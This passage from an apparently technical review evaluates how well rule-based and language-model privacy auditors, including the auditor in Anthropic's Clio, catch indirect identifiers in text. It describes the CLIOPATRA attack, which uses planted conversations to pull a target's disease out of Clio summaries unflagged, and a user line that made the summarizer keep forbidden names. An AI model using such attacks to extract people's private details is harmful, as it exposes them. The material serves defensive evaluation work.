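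Even a model that looks for combinations lacks population figures. It may be able to estimate roughly what share of people are 47 or work as teachers, but it also needs the size of the population to calculate how many people match. With the shares used earlier, about 1 person in 6,000 is a 47-year-old woman who teaches. That is 3 people in a district of 20,000 and nearly 10,000 in a country of 60 million. The passage doesn't give the district, so the model has to assume a population size. It also can't check whether jobs and ages are related there, and accounting for that relationship raised the earlier estimate from 3 people to 8.

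The auditor also lacks the adversary's background knowledge. A colleague who has heard about the night sweats could recognize the person without knowing how many people fit the description. A stranger may have read another summary from the same batch that names the district, while the auditor checks each summary separately. Clio's level 4 covers this kind of text, which identifies someone "given the right context", and Clio keeps it. An operator could partly make up for this by adding a threat model to the prompt that describes the likely readers and lists the other documents they have. The auditor would still have to estimate how many people fit the description.

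These causes fit the result of the CLIOPATRA attack, in which Clio's auditor flagged none of the summaries that revealed a target's disease. A disease is sensitive, but it isn't a name or a place, and a text that mentions one may identify the person only to readers who already know who it is about.

### Names that look like something else

Language models miss even some direct identifiers, which are the easy case for an auditor. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. They put each name into short passages that make sense whether it refers to a person or to something else. One passage describes finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site and then refers to "the culprit". Adomite is a real surname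 one letter away from the mineral adamite, and popular models took it for a substance.

The team tested 12 language models with a prompt that asks for a list of personal details. The models found nearly all of the common American first names used for comparison, except for one small model that found 87%. The strongest models missed around 20% of the ambiguous names on average. GPT-5-mini did best, missing 18% when the five kinds of name are weighted equally, while GPT-5 missed 38%. Names resembling minerals were the hardest to find, and GPT-5 found only 12% of them.

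Flair, a traditional named-entity tagger, missed 24% on the same measure, less than most of the language models, and never reported a name that wasn't there. So being able to reason about a passage did not give the models a clear advantage here. People also found the passages hard, and 204 volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often got wrong.

A model could also give different answers for the same name in different passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the better models, was inconsistent for at least 10% of the names in every ambiguous category, even though the passages within each category had the same structure and theme. An auditor may therefore catch a name in one summary and miss it in another.

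When Pham and colleagues added an example of a woman with a place-like name to the prompt, the share of ambiguous names that Gemini 2.5 Flash found rose from 78% to 95%. The example closely resembled the test, so an operator couldn't expect this much improvement in practice. But the result suggests that an example of a teacher identified by her age and job might help an auditor more than another example with a name in it.

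Newer models do better without such help. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92–93% of the ambiguous names and made no false reports, while GPT-5-mini found 86%. Models are getting better at recognising unusual names, but that is a different task from noticing that several ordinary details together identify a person.

Pham and colleagues also tested two parts of Clio, using Claude models and the published prompts. They gave the summarizer invented conversations in which a user asks for help paraphrasing a passage. On average, 3.9% of the summaries repeated an ambiguous name, even though the prompt forbids proper nouns. When the team added a line from the user asking the model to keep the name intact, "even if it looks like a typo", the leak rate rose to 18.2%. The user's line was meant for the chatbot, but the summarizer apparently followed it too. For common names, the rate stayed at 7.6%. Most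 of those leaks were names that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia.

The leaks were in summaries of single conversations, which Clio produces in its first stage and would not publish. When the team passed the leaking summaries to Clio's auditor, ambiguous names received an average rating of 2.28, low enough for removal. Common names averaged 1.36, so the auditor was less sure about the ambiguous ones. Mineral-like names averaged 3.35, above the pass mark. In the real system, a name would also have to remain after Clio combines many summaries into one description.

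Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio instructs the model not to include private information when it describes a cluster, but Pham and colleagues noticed that the published prompt for this step contains no such instruction. If the published prompt is complete, the auditor has more private information to catch than the description of the system suggests.

### Whether smaller models can do the job

Many operators want to run an auditor on their own hardware so that they don't have to send unchecked text elsewhere. Grötzner and Tippe argue in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026) that small models are not yet good enough for this. They designed a gateway that rewrites a user's prompt before it goes to an outside AI provider. A language model follows a codebook of written decision rules based on the GDPR, and replaces revealing details with more general ones until the text could describe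 at least five people or organisations.

The gateway neutralised 90% of the risks to trade secrets, while pattern matching neutralised less than 5%. This is good evidence that a codebook can help a model find things that have no fixed format, but weaker evidence about identifying people, because a standard PII tool has no category for trade secrets and was bound to do badly. The figure of five is also the model's own estimate. Grötzner and Tippe acknowledge that nobody can list the whole population a prompt might refer to, so the gateway lacks population figures, like any other model-based auditor.

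The paper concludes that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters cannot currently reason at the depth required. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.985 with the length of the model's written reasoning, but it describes that correlation inconsistently. It links longer reasoning to better protection in one place, which would be an important finding, and to more computation in another, which is true almost by definition. Even a link to better protection would not show that size is the obstacle, because a more capable model might both reason for longer and judge better.

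The results on ambiguous names don't show a simple effect of size either. Averaged over the five kinds of names, the open model gpt-oss-20B found 77% and the much more capable GPT-5 found 62%, though gpt-oss-20B made more false reports. Spotting names is easier than estimating how many people fit a description, so Grötzner and Tippe may still be right about the harder task. A fair test would give the same codebook to several sizes of one model family and limit them to the same length of reasoning.

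### Cost and repeatability

Pattern-based auditors need little computing power. Privacy Filter uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token and can run on a laptop or in a web browser. Rules and checksums need even less computing power.

A model-based auditor costs more than a pattern-based one because it has to read a long prompt and write an answer for every text. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, not counting the audit. If the audit prompt takes about 1,000 tokens and the reply 150, each check costs roughly half a cent at the prices they used. Checking Clio's roughly 1,000 clusters would cost around $5, while checking all 100,000 conversation summaries separately would cost about $525, more than ten times as much as the rest of the process. The expense therefore matters mainly for systems that check every message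 rather than only the grouped results they publish.

The older methods are also more repeatable. The same version of Presidio with the same settings should give the same findings for the same text, and it can log how it reached each one. Language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. The PII purifier's sample code sets it to 0 and Clio's auditor uses 0.05, which makes answers more stable but does not guarantee identical ones. A model can explain its rating, but the explanation may not reflect how it actually produced the rating. When a provider retires a model, the operator has to test the replacement from scratch.

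An auditor can give consistent results on the same text and still be sensitive to wording. For example, Privacy Filter may give the same answer every time it processes a sentence but a different one when the clue moves to the other side of the phone number. Evaluators therefore need to test rewordings of the same leak as well as repeated runs on the same text.

Operators can combine the two methods in Microsoft's Presidio by adding a language model as another recogniser alongside the rules. The rules can then catch card numbers consistently and with little compute, while the model looks for less regular details. But if the model only returns its own list of separate findings, the combined auditor still doesn't estimate how many people fit all the findings.

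## Which indirect identifiers auditors miss

An auditor can catch every date in a text and still miss every mention of a job, so an evaluator needs a list of the kinds of clues a text might contain. The most detailed published list comes from medicine. *Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025) sorts the indirect identifiers in hospital discharge summaries into nine categories. The researchers had several adversaries in mind, including the patient's acquaintances, relatives and medical staff.

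### Nine categories from hospital records

The team took 100 summaries of 500 to 2,500 words from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with names and other direct identifiers already removed. Two researchers separately marked every stretch of text that fitted a category, then merged their work into 6,199 marks, or about 62 per summary. The team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 75 summaries to tag the categories and tested it on the other 25.

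In the table, agreement is an F1 score that compares the two researchers' marks, and 1 would mean that they always agreed.

| Category | Examples | Marks | Agreement | Share BERT found (items tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ages, "postoperative day number 5" | 4,006 | 0.89 | 97% (1,006) |
| Facilities and staff | "ICU", "nursing team" | 1,421 | 0.85 | 92% (362) |
| Family | Adoption, relatives' illnesses | 273 | 0.87 | 96% (73) |
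| Lifestyle | Diet, sport, smoking | 144 | 0.88 | 86% (35) |
| Appearance | Weight, scars, tattoos | 132 | 0.62 | 59% (29) |
| Circumstances | How an accident happened, refusing medication | 99 | 0.59 | 23% (30) |
| Social and economic status | Job, insurance, criminal record | 59 | 0.78 | 71% (14) |
| Other | Language, ethnicity, sexual orientation | 33 | 0.52 | 14% (7) |
| Details | A direct identifier left in by mistake, or a description of one | 32 | 0.41 | 50% (4) |

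BERT found 93% of all the items, but 88% of the test items fall into just two categories, one for times and one for facilities and staff. Without those categories, it found about 71%, and without family details as well, 56%. BERT did worst on rare and varied details, which are often the most identifying. It found only about 7 of the 30 descriptions of circumstances, though a witness or a newspaper reader might recognise a patient from one of them.

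Some of these misses may be disputes over labels. BERT got credit only if it chose the right category, but an auditor that marked a job as a family detail would still have flagged it. The two researchers also disagreed most in the categories where BERT did badly, so the right answer was not always clear.

Baroud and colleagues also prompted four open language models to list the same details. None found more than 47% of them. Qwen2.5-14B had the best F1 score, but it found only 42%, and giving it three worked examples reduced that to 28%. The models sometimes invented details or changed the wording of real ones, which the scoring counted as errors. The models were also modest by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model would notice.

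The nine categories omit two important identifiers, gender and the patient's own illness. Illness is presumably missing because a discharge summary would be useless without it. A prompt in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) for estimating the privacy risk of questions sent to chatbots covers both, with categories for gender, physical health, mental health and reproductive health, as well as pets, finance and education.

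### What counts as a miss

Published miss rates measure different things. Baroud and colleagues counted stretches of text, while Krčo and colleagues tested whether a language model could still work out a detail after an anonymiser had processed the text. By that second measure, most tools hid more than 30–40% of dates of birth, and some did well on race and state of residence when the text stated them plainly. For the other details, including gender, marital status, education, occupation and citizenship, the tools rarely hid more than 20%. When the text only implied a detail, most tools hid fewer than 10%.

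The same tools also deleted words that identify nobody. A GLiNER tagger removed "I" and "me and my buddies", Presidio removed "today", and Microsoft's Azure service removed "patient". Krčo and colleagues suggest that the taggers confuse such words with the people and times labelled in standard training datasets. In one transcript of a call about a youth science programme, GLiNER masked the speaker labels "Target" and "Other" but left "I'm a Springfield local" and "I'll turn fifteen this December". An evaluator who only counted flags would give GLiNER credit for this transcript.

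An auditor has to catch the identifying details that a summarizer fails to leave out. Before running their attack, Annamalai and colleagues used their 100 invented medical chats to test how well models from four families follow the instruction in Clio's first stage to leave out PII. The table gives the percentage of chats whose summary kept each kind of detail.

| Summarizer | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
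|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22 | 53 | 27 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 | 53 | 42 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 57 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 44 | 63 | 92 | 73 |

The summaries do not clearly violate Clio's instruction, which gives names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses as examples of PII and could reasonably be read as allowing "a woman with lung cancer". Clio also does not publish these first-stage summaries. But an operator who relies on such an instruction should expect about half of the summaries to reveal the person's gender.

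### Pronouns and other gender marks

Gender shows in pronouns, titles such as "Mrs", nouns such as "widow", and phrases such as "her husband". Any one of these roughly halves the candidate set.

In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) come closest to showing how auditors treat pronouns. They inserted invented personal details into anonymised hospital records and refugee cases, then asked language models for summaries that left such details out. Some summaries still contained sentences such as "She presented with sudden-onset severe headache and nausea." Presidio and GPT-4o both failed to detect the pronouns, even though GPT-4o's prompt defined gender information to include "pronouns such as he, she, him, her".

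People also miss pronouns. Two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 hospital records and left out all names, dates, places and races, but their pronouns revealed 4% of the gender details. The rate was 8% for GPT-4o, 16% for DeepSeek-Chat and 26% for Llama-3.3-70B. In a separate check, annotators compared two models' summaries of 100 records. They found nothing revealing in either summary for 95 records, and nothing in DeepSeek's summaries of the other five. Their instructions listed gender as something to look for, so they may have missed some pronouns.

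No study seems to have published a miss rate for pronouns separately from other gender marks. Hughes and colleagues count pronouns as part of gender. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its main results, although its editing software has separate word lists for pronouns and gendered nouns, titles, and family terms. An evaluator could measure the rate with little effort by writing passages in which a pronoun is the only gender mark and counting how often the auditor lists it.

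Context can reveal gender even if an auditor catches every pronoun. Duong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of patients from medical exam questions, after a tool had removed the direct identifiers. Given descriptions of a man and a woman, the model rated the man as more likely to be male 89% of the time. The team's editor then replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and neutralised or redacted the other gendered words on its lists. The figure fell only to 73%, compared with 50% for chance. The remaining clues are in the context, which could include a pregnancy or a prostate operation.

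Removing names also makes it harder for software to tell whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to. In a set of European court judgments, Duong and colleagues' editor could not link 90% of the cues it edited to a specific person. A language model that read the original judgments attributed 97.5% of those unclear cues to people whose privacy the editor was supposed to protect. An auditor should therefore not dismiss a pronoun just because it is unclear whom it refers to.

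Word lists are riskiest for people who use less common forms. Duong and colleagues' editor leaves "Mx." and newly coined pronouns unchanged. *Textwash* (Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes, 2022) presents an anonymiser built on a trained tagger, which has a similar problem. In its sample outputs, the tool replaces "he" and "she" with PRONOUN but leaves "they" in place. If everyone else's pronouns are removed, a remaining "they" places the person in a much smaller group than "he" or "she" would.

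### Age and life stage

The phrase "in her forties" matches about ten times as many people as an exact age does. Words such as "retired" or "sophomore" and remarks such as "I turned 18 just before the pandemic" also reveal a rough age.

Exact ages should be easy to detect. BERT found 97% of the items in the category that includes them, but most of those items are clock times and days of treatment, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it detects ages. How often summarizers kept a detail varied more for age than for any other detail except symptoms, and Gemma kept it in only 2% of summaries. Hughes and colleagues found a similar contrast in style, with one model writing "A 43-year-old female patient" and another "an elderly patient".

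A person's date of birth can also be spread across a text, with the age in one place and the birthday in another. Krčo and colleagues suggested this split to the model that wrote their hardest test texts. An auditor that checks each passage separately might flag neither. None of these studies reports a separate miss rate for life-stage words such as "retired", so an evaluator should test them as well as stated ages such as "68".

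### Symptoms, diagnoses and treatments

How far a health detail narrows the candidate set depends on how rare it is and who is reading. A disease that affects 1 person in 2,000 would leave about ten candidates in a district of 20,000. Neighbours might notice a treatment such as dialysis three times a week.

Health details are also often what an adversary wants to learn. Claude Haiku 3 dropped the symptoms from most of its summaries but kept the disease in nearly half of them, even though the disease is usually more sensitive.

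An operator can add a medical tagger to Presidio to detect mentions of illness. Telling a model-based auditor to look for health information is also easy, and Rescriber, one of the prompts that Krčo and colleagues tested, lists it as a type of PII. Deciding which mentions to flag is harder. In a summary of medical conversations, nearly every sentence mentions a symptom or a treatment, so an auditor that flagged them all would reject the whole summary.

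### Family and relationships

A family detail can identify someone through a relative. If a summary mentions that a patient's daughter had a heart attack at 40, anyone who knows the daughter can identify the patient. Marriages, twins and adoptions also reduce the number of people the text could describe, and words such as "husband" and "mother" may reveal gender.

BERT found 96% of family details, probably because most of them contain one of a few words, such as "son" or "sister". Masking such a word does not always hide the fact. In one of Krčo and colleagues' examples, a Llama model masked "husband" but left the rest of the sentence, which said that he "passed away two winters ago", so a reader can still tell that the speaker is widowed. This may partly explain why tools that recognise family words rarely hid marital status.

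People also disagree about which family details matter. One of Hughes and colleagues' annotators counted it as a leak when a summary listed the illnesses of both of the patient's parents. Whether such a case is a leak depends on whether the adversary might know the family, so an evaluator who includes such cases should decide how to label them in advance.

### Occupation and workplace

A job can narrow the set of people a text might describe to 1 in 40, for a teacher, or to one person in the country, for the head of a national agency. Naming the workplace can narrow it further, as "the village school" does for a reader who knows the village.

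Unlike most other pattern-based tools, Textwash has a category for jobs. Its tagger found 65% of the words that Kleinberg and colleagues had labelled as part of an occupation, compared with 91% for surnames and 95% for phone numbers. More than half of the words it labelled as occupations were something else. As with BERT, a job that it put in another category counted as a miss even though the tool would still have masked it, so the true miss rate is probably below 35%. BERT found about 10 of 14 details in the category that combines jobs with insurance and criminal records.

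Taggers can also flag the wrong words. When someone described working "as a gaming services worker", Azure masked "worker" but left "gaming services", the informative part. In Duong and colleagues' exam questions, the tool that masked occupations mostly masked the doctor's job or words that were not jobs. An evaluator should therefore check that the auditor flagged the words that reveal the job, and that the job belongs to the person the text is about.

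### Dates and sequences of events

Dates help an adversary who has another record to compare them with. If a hospital admits 50 people a day, someone who knows the day of admission has 50 candidates, and an exact age would usually reduce them to one. Relative dates can be as informative as calendar dates, because a reader who knows when an operation took place can convert every "postoperative day" in the record into a calendar date.

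Auditors detect most dates and times. Textwash's tagger found 95% of the words in references to specific days, slightly below BERT's figure for times in general. But auditors also raise too many false alarms. Baroud and colleagues marked about 40 mentions of times and ages in each discharge summary, few of which would help anyone outside the hospital identify the patient.

The order of events is harder to catch because no single word reveals it. "He lost his job, moved back in with his parents and then had the accident" contains no date, but a friend might recognise him at once from the sequence. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* classifies such changes as events, separate from lasting traits such as gender, so "laid off" counts as an event and "construction worker" as an occupation. None of these studies measures how often auditors notice a revealing sequence.

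### Places described but not named

A text can reveal a place without naming it. Krčo and colleagues give the example of someone who catches the BART to work, which places them in the San Francisco Bay Area. A description can also be more precise than a name. If 20,000 candidates all live in a district with one halfway house of 20 residents, "lives in a halfway house" narrows them to 20, while the district's name would not narrow them at all.

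Baroud and colleagues put descriptions of this kind in their "details" category. The two researchers agreed less about it than about any other category, and BERT found two of the four test items. Four items are too few to give a useful miss rate, but the failures in Krčo and colleagues' examples suggest why the task is hard. GPT-4.1 left in a remark that children in "our district" had visited the Tech Museum in San Jose. The remark is about a school trip, and it reveals where the speaker might live only if a reader considers why the speaker would know about the trip.

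Even named places can remain in the text if they appear more than once. A GLiNER tagger masked "Montana" when the speaker said they lived there, but left it in a later remark about "Montana winters".

### Distinctive events

An unusual event can by itself identify a person to anyone who has heard about it. In one of Baroud and colleagues' invented examples, a patient "crashed his car into a dumpster". A stranger could learn the patient's name from a local news report about the crash.

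Taggers are poorly suited to these events because no fixed vocabulary marks them. BERT missed 77% of the real circumstances, and only 18% of what it marked as circumstances was correct. Textwash did better with its catch-all label for "other identifying attributes", finding 74% of the labelled words.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested how people use the details that remain. Volunteers wrote descriptions of very famous people, lesser-known people and invented people. Textwash anonymised the descriptions, and other volunteers tried to name the subjects. They identified 18% of the very famous people but only 2% of the lesser-known ones. When asked which details had helped, they mentioned Adele's weight loss and Ed Sheeran's ginger hair. Neither detail is rare, and an auditor would have little reason to flag it. The volunteers could use these details because they already knew a great deal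 about the singers, much as a colleague knows about the teacher in the running passage. The low rate for lesser-known people therefore suggests that strangers would rarely identify them, but colleagues, friends or relatives still might.

### Habits of language

Spelling, dialect and favourite phrases can hint at someone's age, gender or country. A redacted transcript preserves most of these habits, while a model-written summary replaces most of them with the model's own wording unless it quotes the person directly.

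For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which the users stated their demographic details. From the remaining unedited messages, a language model inferred country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the information about country and gender. The model could use what people talked about as well as how they wrote, so the scores do not measure how much came from language alone.

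A model's wording may also carry information about the person it describes. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, after they had been anonymised and then made gender-neutral. A simple classifier still predicted gender correctly for 88% of Gemini's résumés, 83% of ChatGPT's and 67% of those from a small Qwen model. Ethnicity was much harder to predict. The words that predicted gender were neutral, and the models showed no consistent pattern of gendered language that an auditor could list.

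No published figure shows how often auditors miss such habits, and a single planted sentence cannot test for them. The classifier learned its clues by comparing many résumés, whereas an auditor normally processes one text at a time. An evaluator would need a large batch of texts by people whose gender or country is known, and would check whether a classifier can still sort the texts by that trait after the audit.

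### The cost of flagging everything

An operator could avoid most of these misses by telling the auditor to flag every pronoun, age, job and symptom. But the average discharge summary contains about 62 marks, so the auditor would reject practically every summary. Removing the clues instead would reduce the running example to "A person has had a health complaint", which is private but useless to a doctor or researcher.

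Some clues are harder than others to remove without damaging the text. Pronouns are easy to neutralise. Duong and colleagues' editor changed only 1.3% of the characters in the exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered 73% of them correctly both before and after, though human judges noticed some grammatical errors. A more aggressive anonymiser changed 52% of the characters and preserved about a third less of the content, yet its output revealed more about the patients' sex. Symptoms are hard to remove without losing important content, because they are often the reason for writing the summary.

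Ages fall in between, since an anonymiser can make them less precise. In the running example, changing "47" to "in her forties" raises the simple estimate from 3 candidates to about 33, while changing "she" to "they" raises it only to 6 or 7. The less precise age protects the woman more, and a medical reader loses very little, but it would not protect her from someone who knows which village school she teaches at.

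The two versions of the passage also make a useful test. Both contain a pronoun, an age, a job and a symptom, so an auditor that only checks for these categories will treat them alike. If the adversary is a stranger who knows the district and the operator requires at least five candidates, the auditor should flag the version with "47" and pass the one with "in her forties".

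## Testing an auditor on labelled examples and on known leaks

The usual way to test an auditor is to have people mark every detail it should flag, then compare its findings with theirs. Recall is the share of the marked details that the auditor flagged, and precision is the share of the auditor's flags that match marked details. If people mark 50 details in a set of documents and an auditor flags 60, of which 40 match, its recall is 80% (40 of 50) and its precision is 67% (40 of 60).

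Another way to test an auditor is to count how many known leaks it flags. Known leaks are texts from which somebody has already extracted private information. Researchers have tested Clio's auditor both ways. It judged 98% of labelled examples correctly, but it flagged none of 163 summaries that had revealed a patient's disease.

### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

Most earlier test sets for privacy tools covered medical records and labelled only a fixed set of details, such as names and dates. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) instead labels anything that could help identify a person. It uses 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe people's lives in detail and usually name them.

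Twelve law students marked up the judgments over two months, at an average of 22 minutes each. For each judgment, a student received the name of one person to protect, and then worked through four steps:

1. Mark every piece of personal information and give its type, such as a person, a date, an organisation or a demographic detail.
2. Decide whether each piece is a direct identifier, an indirect identifier or safe to leave in.
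3. Note whether it is confidential, as health and religion are.
4. Link different mentions of the same thing, such as "John Smith" and "Mr Smith".

The students had to imagine a motivated adversary who could use anything on the web except the judgment itself. Without that exception the task would be impossible, because anyone could find the original by searching for a phrase from it. Students also reviewed some of each other's work in pairs, and when in doubt they tried to find the person online from the details that remained.

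The students marked 155,006 mentions of personal information. They classed 4.4% as direct identifiers, 63% as indirect identifiers and the rest as safe.

The benchmark has two weaknesses for testing indirect identifiers. It leaves pronouns unmarked, because Pilán and colleagues considered that they reveal little except gender, so an auditor that misses every "she" loses no points. The students also started from text that a named-entity tagger and some hand-written rules had already marked, and they added only 18% of the final mentions themselves. They may have overlooked some clues that the software had missed, in which case the benchmark would overrate tools that miss the same clues.

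### Why equal weight per mark misleads

Suppose a case note names a patient four times and contains 16 dates. One tool masks all the dates and three of the names. Another masks all four names but only 10 of the dates. If every mention counts equally, the first tool scores 95% (19 of 20) and the second 70% (14 of 20), even though only the first tool's output still contains the patient's name.

To prevent this, Pilán and colleagues changed the scoring so that a tool gets credit for a detail only if it masks every mention of it. Masking three mentions out of four counts as a failure. They also calculate recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers. In the example, the first tool would score 0% on direct identifiers and the second would score 100%.

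Direct identifiers need a separate score because they make up only about 6% of the mentions that the students wanted to mask. A tool could miss all of them, catch everything else and still have a recall of about 94%.

The team tested several tools on 127 of the judgments. One was Longformer, a language model they had trained on other judgments from the benchmark.

| Tool | Overall recall | Recall, direct identifiers | Recall, indirect identifiers | Precision |
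|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tagger | 91% | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Presidio, default settings | 71% | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| Presidio, also masking organisations | 78% | 46% | 80% | 54% |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 92% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Presidio did poorly on direct identifiers, which is not apparent from its overall recall. It missed every court case number because it had no type for them, and a case number directly identifies the applicant. The general-purpose tagger found the case numbers partly by luck, because the team had set it to mask numbers of four or more digits. It would probably have missed case numbers that contained letters.

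Longformer's 100% is also less impressive because the model had trained on about a thousand judgments with the same kind of case number, and an auditor tends to do well on a test that resembles its training data. Even with this training, Longformer had particular trouble with demographic and miscellaneous details, which can take almost any form.

Even with separate scores for direct and indirect identifiers, the benchmark counts all indirect identifiers equally, so masking "since March" in the running passage would earn as much credit as masking the woman's age.

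Precision has a similar weakness because it treats all wrongly masked words alike, even though masking "the" does less damage than masking a diagnosis. Pilán and colleagues therefore weight each masked word by how hard it is to guess, using the negative logarithm of the probability that BERT gives the word based on the rest of the document. This weighting raises the precision of Presidio's default settings from 76% to 79%, because the words Presidio masked needlessly were slightly easier to guess than the other words it masked.

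### When annotators disagree

The students often disagreed about what to mask. They gave the same stretch of text the same label (direct, indirect or safe) only 67% of the time. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because hiding a person's job may protect them as well as hiding their home town would.

The benchmark therefore keeps every annotator's choices and pools them for scoring. In the paper's worked example, a British researcher called John Doe brings a case against Sweden. Both annotators mark his name and the case number as direct identifiers, and the date as an indirect one. The first annotator also marks "British", while the second marks "Kingdom of Sweden" and "researcher". Together they make five marks for indirect identifiers, two from the first and three from the second.

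A tool that copied the first annotator would match three of those five marks and score 60%, even though a trained person considered that version safe. A tool that copied the second would score 80%. To reach 100%, a tool would have to mask everything that either annotator chose. An evaluator should therefore compare an auditor's recall on indirect identifiers with the score that one annotator gets against the others, because 100% may be neither achievable nor desirable.

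### The 1,237 examples for Clio's auditor

Examples with marked passages suit an auditor that picks out passages. Clio's auditor instead gives each cluster description a single rating from 1 to 5, so testing it required whole descriptions labelled private or safe.

Tamkin and colleagues assembled 1,237 labelled descriptions. Of these, 607 were safe descriptions of real clusters from a Clio run. They made the 630 private ones by subtly inserting fictional private information into safe descriptions, partly by hand and partly with language models. An auditor rating of 1 or 2 counted as private, and 3 or higher as safe. The auditor classified 98% of the descriptions correctly.

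The paper doesn't divide the errors into missed leaks and false alarms, but the total sets limits on both. An error rate of 2% means about 25 errors:

- If all 25 were missed leaks, the auditor caught 605 of 630, which is a sensitivity of 96%.
- If all 25 were false alarms, it caught every leak, and its false positive rate was 4.1% (25 of 607).

Because 98% is rounded, there could have been as many as 30 errors, which would make the lowest possible sensitivity 95%. The auditor was therefore very good at detecting the kind of leaks in this test.

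Accuracy is a fair measure here only because about half the examples are leaks. Real output contains far fewer. If 15 of 1,000 descriptions leak something, an auditor that never flags anything is right 98.5% of the time. An auditor that errs on 2% of leaks and 2% of safe descriptions will catch nearly all 15 leaks but also raise about 20 false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags will be correct.

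The score also depends on which leaks the makers inserted. Tamkin and colleagues give names, addresses and financial details as examples but do not say how many descriptions contained each. A revealing combination, such as the teacher's sex, age and job, takes more work to insert and label than a name, because somebody has to estimate how many people it fits. If 25 of the 630 private descriptions contained such combinations, the auditor could have missed every one and still scored 98%.

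The "safe" labels can also be wrong. If the person who judged a description safe overlooked a revealing combination of details, the auditor would be marked correct for overlooking it too.

### The audit of 5,000 conversations

Tamkin and colleagues then used the auditor to measure how much private information remained at each stage of Clio. The paper's text gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations, but its table of data sources lists 25,000 for the same analysis. The auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations as private (a score of 1 or 2). After Clio summarised each conversation, the figure was about 1.5%. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions got a 5, and the few others got a 4.

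The paper describes the final amount of private information as "undetectable", which is true only in a narrow sense, because all of these figures come from the auditor. A kind of leak that the auditor cannot recognise would count as zero at every stage. The fall from 10% to 1.5% is therefore good evidence that summarising removes names and similar details, but not that it removes revealing combinations of details.

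The final zero may also rest on a small number of descriptions. Anthropic doesn't disclose the number of clusters, because it could help people avoid detection when they misuse Claude. But the paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, so 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 clusters. Even with a perfect auditor, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 25,000 conversations and 250 clusters, that upper limit would be about 1.2%.

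The auditor rated every cluster description 4 or 5, so it had nothing to remove. The audit therefore shows more about Clio's earlier stages than about whether the auditor would catch their failures.

Tamkin and colleagues defend Clio's design as several imperfect layers that together protect users. How well that works depends on whether the layers fail on the same texts. If two layers each miss 10% of leaks, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same leaks. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It seems serious for Clio because its summarizers and its auditor are all Claude models, and their prompts illustrate private information mainly with names, places and other proper nouns.

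### The 163 summaries that revealed a disease

The test on known leaks used summaries from the CLIOPATRA attack, which relies on planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues ran the version used here on copies of Clio built from four families of language models, with about 100 invented patients per family. The adversary knew each patient's age, gender and five symptoms.

The attack extracted the correct disease from 163 cluster summaries: 77 from the Qwen models, 37 from Gemma, 26 from Claude and 23 from Llama. Two auditors then rated each summary on Clio's scale. One was a model from the same family as the rest of the pipeline, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable than most of the other models.

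Neither auditor flagged any of the 163 summaries. The prompt reserves a score of 5 for text with no specific identifying details, and 94 summaries (57.7%) received it. The models' justifications were that the summaries contained no names or locations, that age and gender are common demographic information, and that the symptoms and conditions were generic.

Each of these observations is reasonable by itself. The models apparently didn't evaluate the details together, although they could have, since their input included the whole summary.

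The prompt's examples, which generally treat descriptions of unnamed people as safe, may have encouraged this. One example, rated 5, describes an unnamed user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Another, rated 1, describes a named 14-year-old boy with family and school problems. Looking mainly for names is sensible when a cluster's description covers hundreds of people, but not when it includes details specific to one person.

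Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models to improve its safeguards. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a stronger model may not help much if the prompt stays the same. Models released since then may do better, and the test would be easy to repeat on them.

### What a score of 0 out of 163 can establish

The auditor might still catch an occasional leak of this kind, despite scoring zero. If its true sensitivity is *p* and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it misses all 163 is (1 − *p*)^163, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1.8%. At 95% confidence, then, the auditor catches fewer than about 2% of leaks like these.

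The 2% limit is probably too precise, because the 163 summaries come from one attack and have similar contents, so they are not independent cases. If the same 100 invented patients served as targets for all four model families, the summaries describe at most 100 different people, and the limit rises to about 3%. The 26 summaries from the Claude models, which are the closest to what Clio itself would produce, give a limit of about 11%. Even 11% would be a very poor sensitivity for the last automated check before publication.

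The test also included no harmless summaries, so it cannot measure false positives. An evaluator who uses its summaries to improve a prompt should mix them with harmless medical summaries and check that the false positive rate stays low.

| | Labelled examples | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tamkin and colleagues | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Private texts | 630 | 163 |
| How they arose | Fictional details inserted into safe descriptions | Summaries from copies of Clio under attack |
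| Private information | Names, addresses, financial details and others | A disease, with age, gender or symptoms |
| Safe texts | 607 | None |
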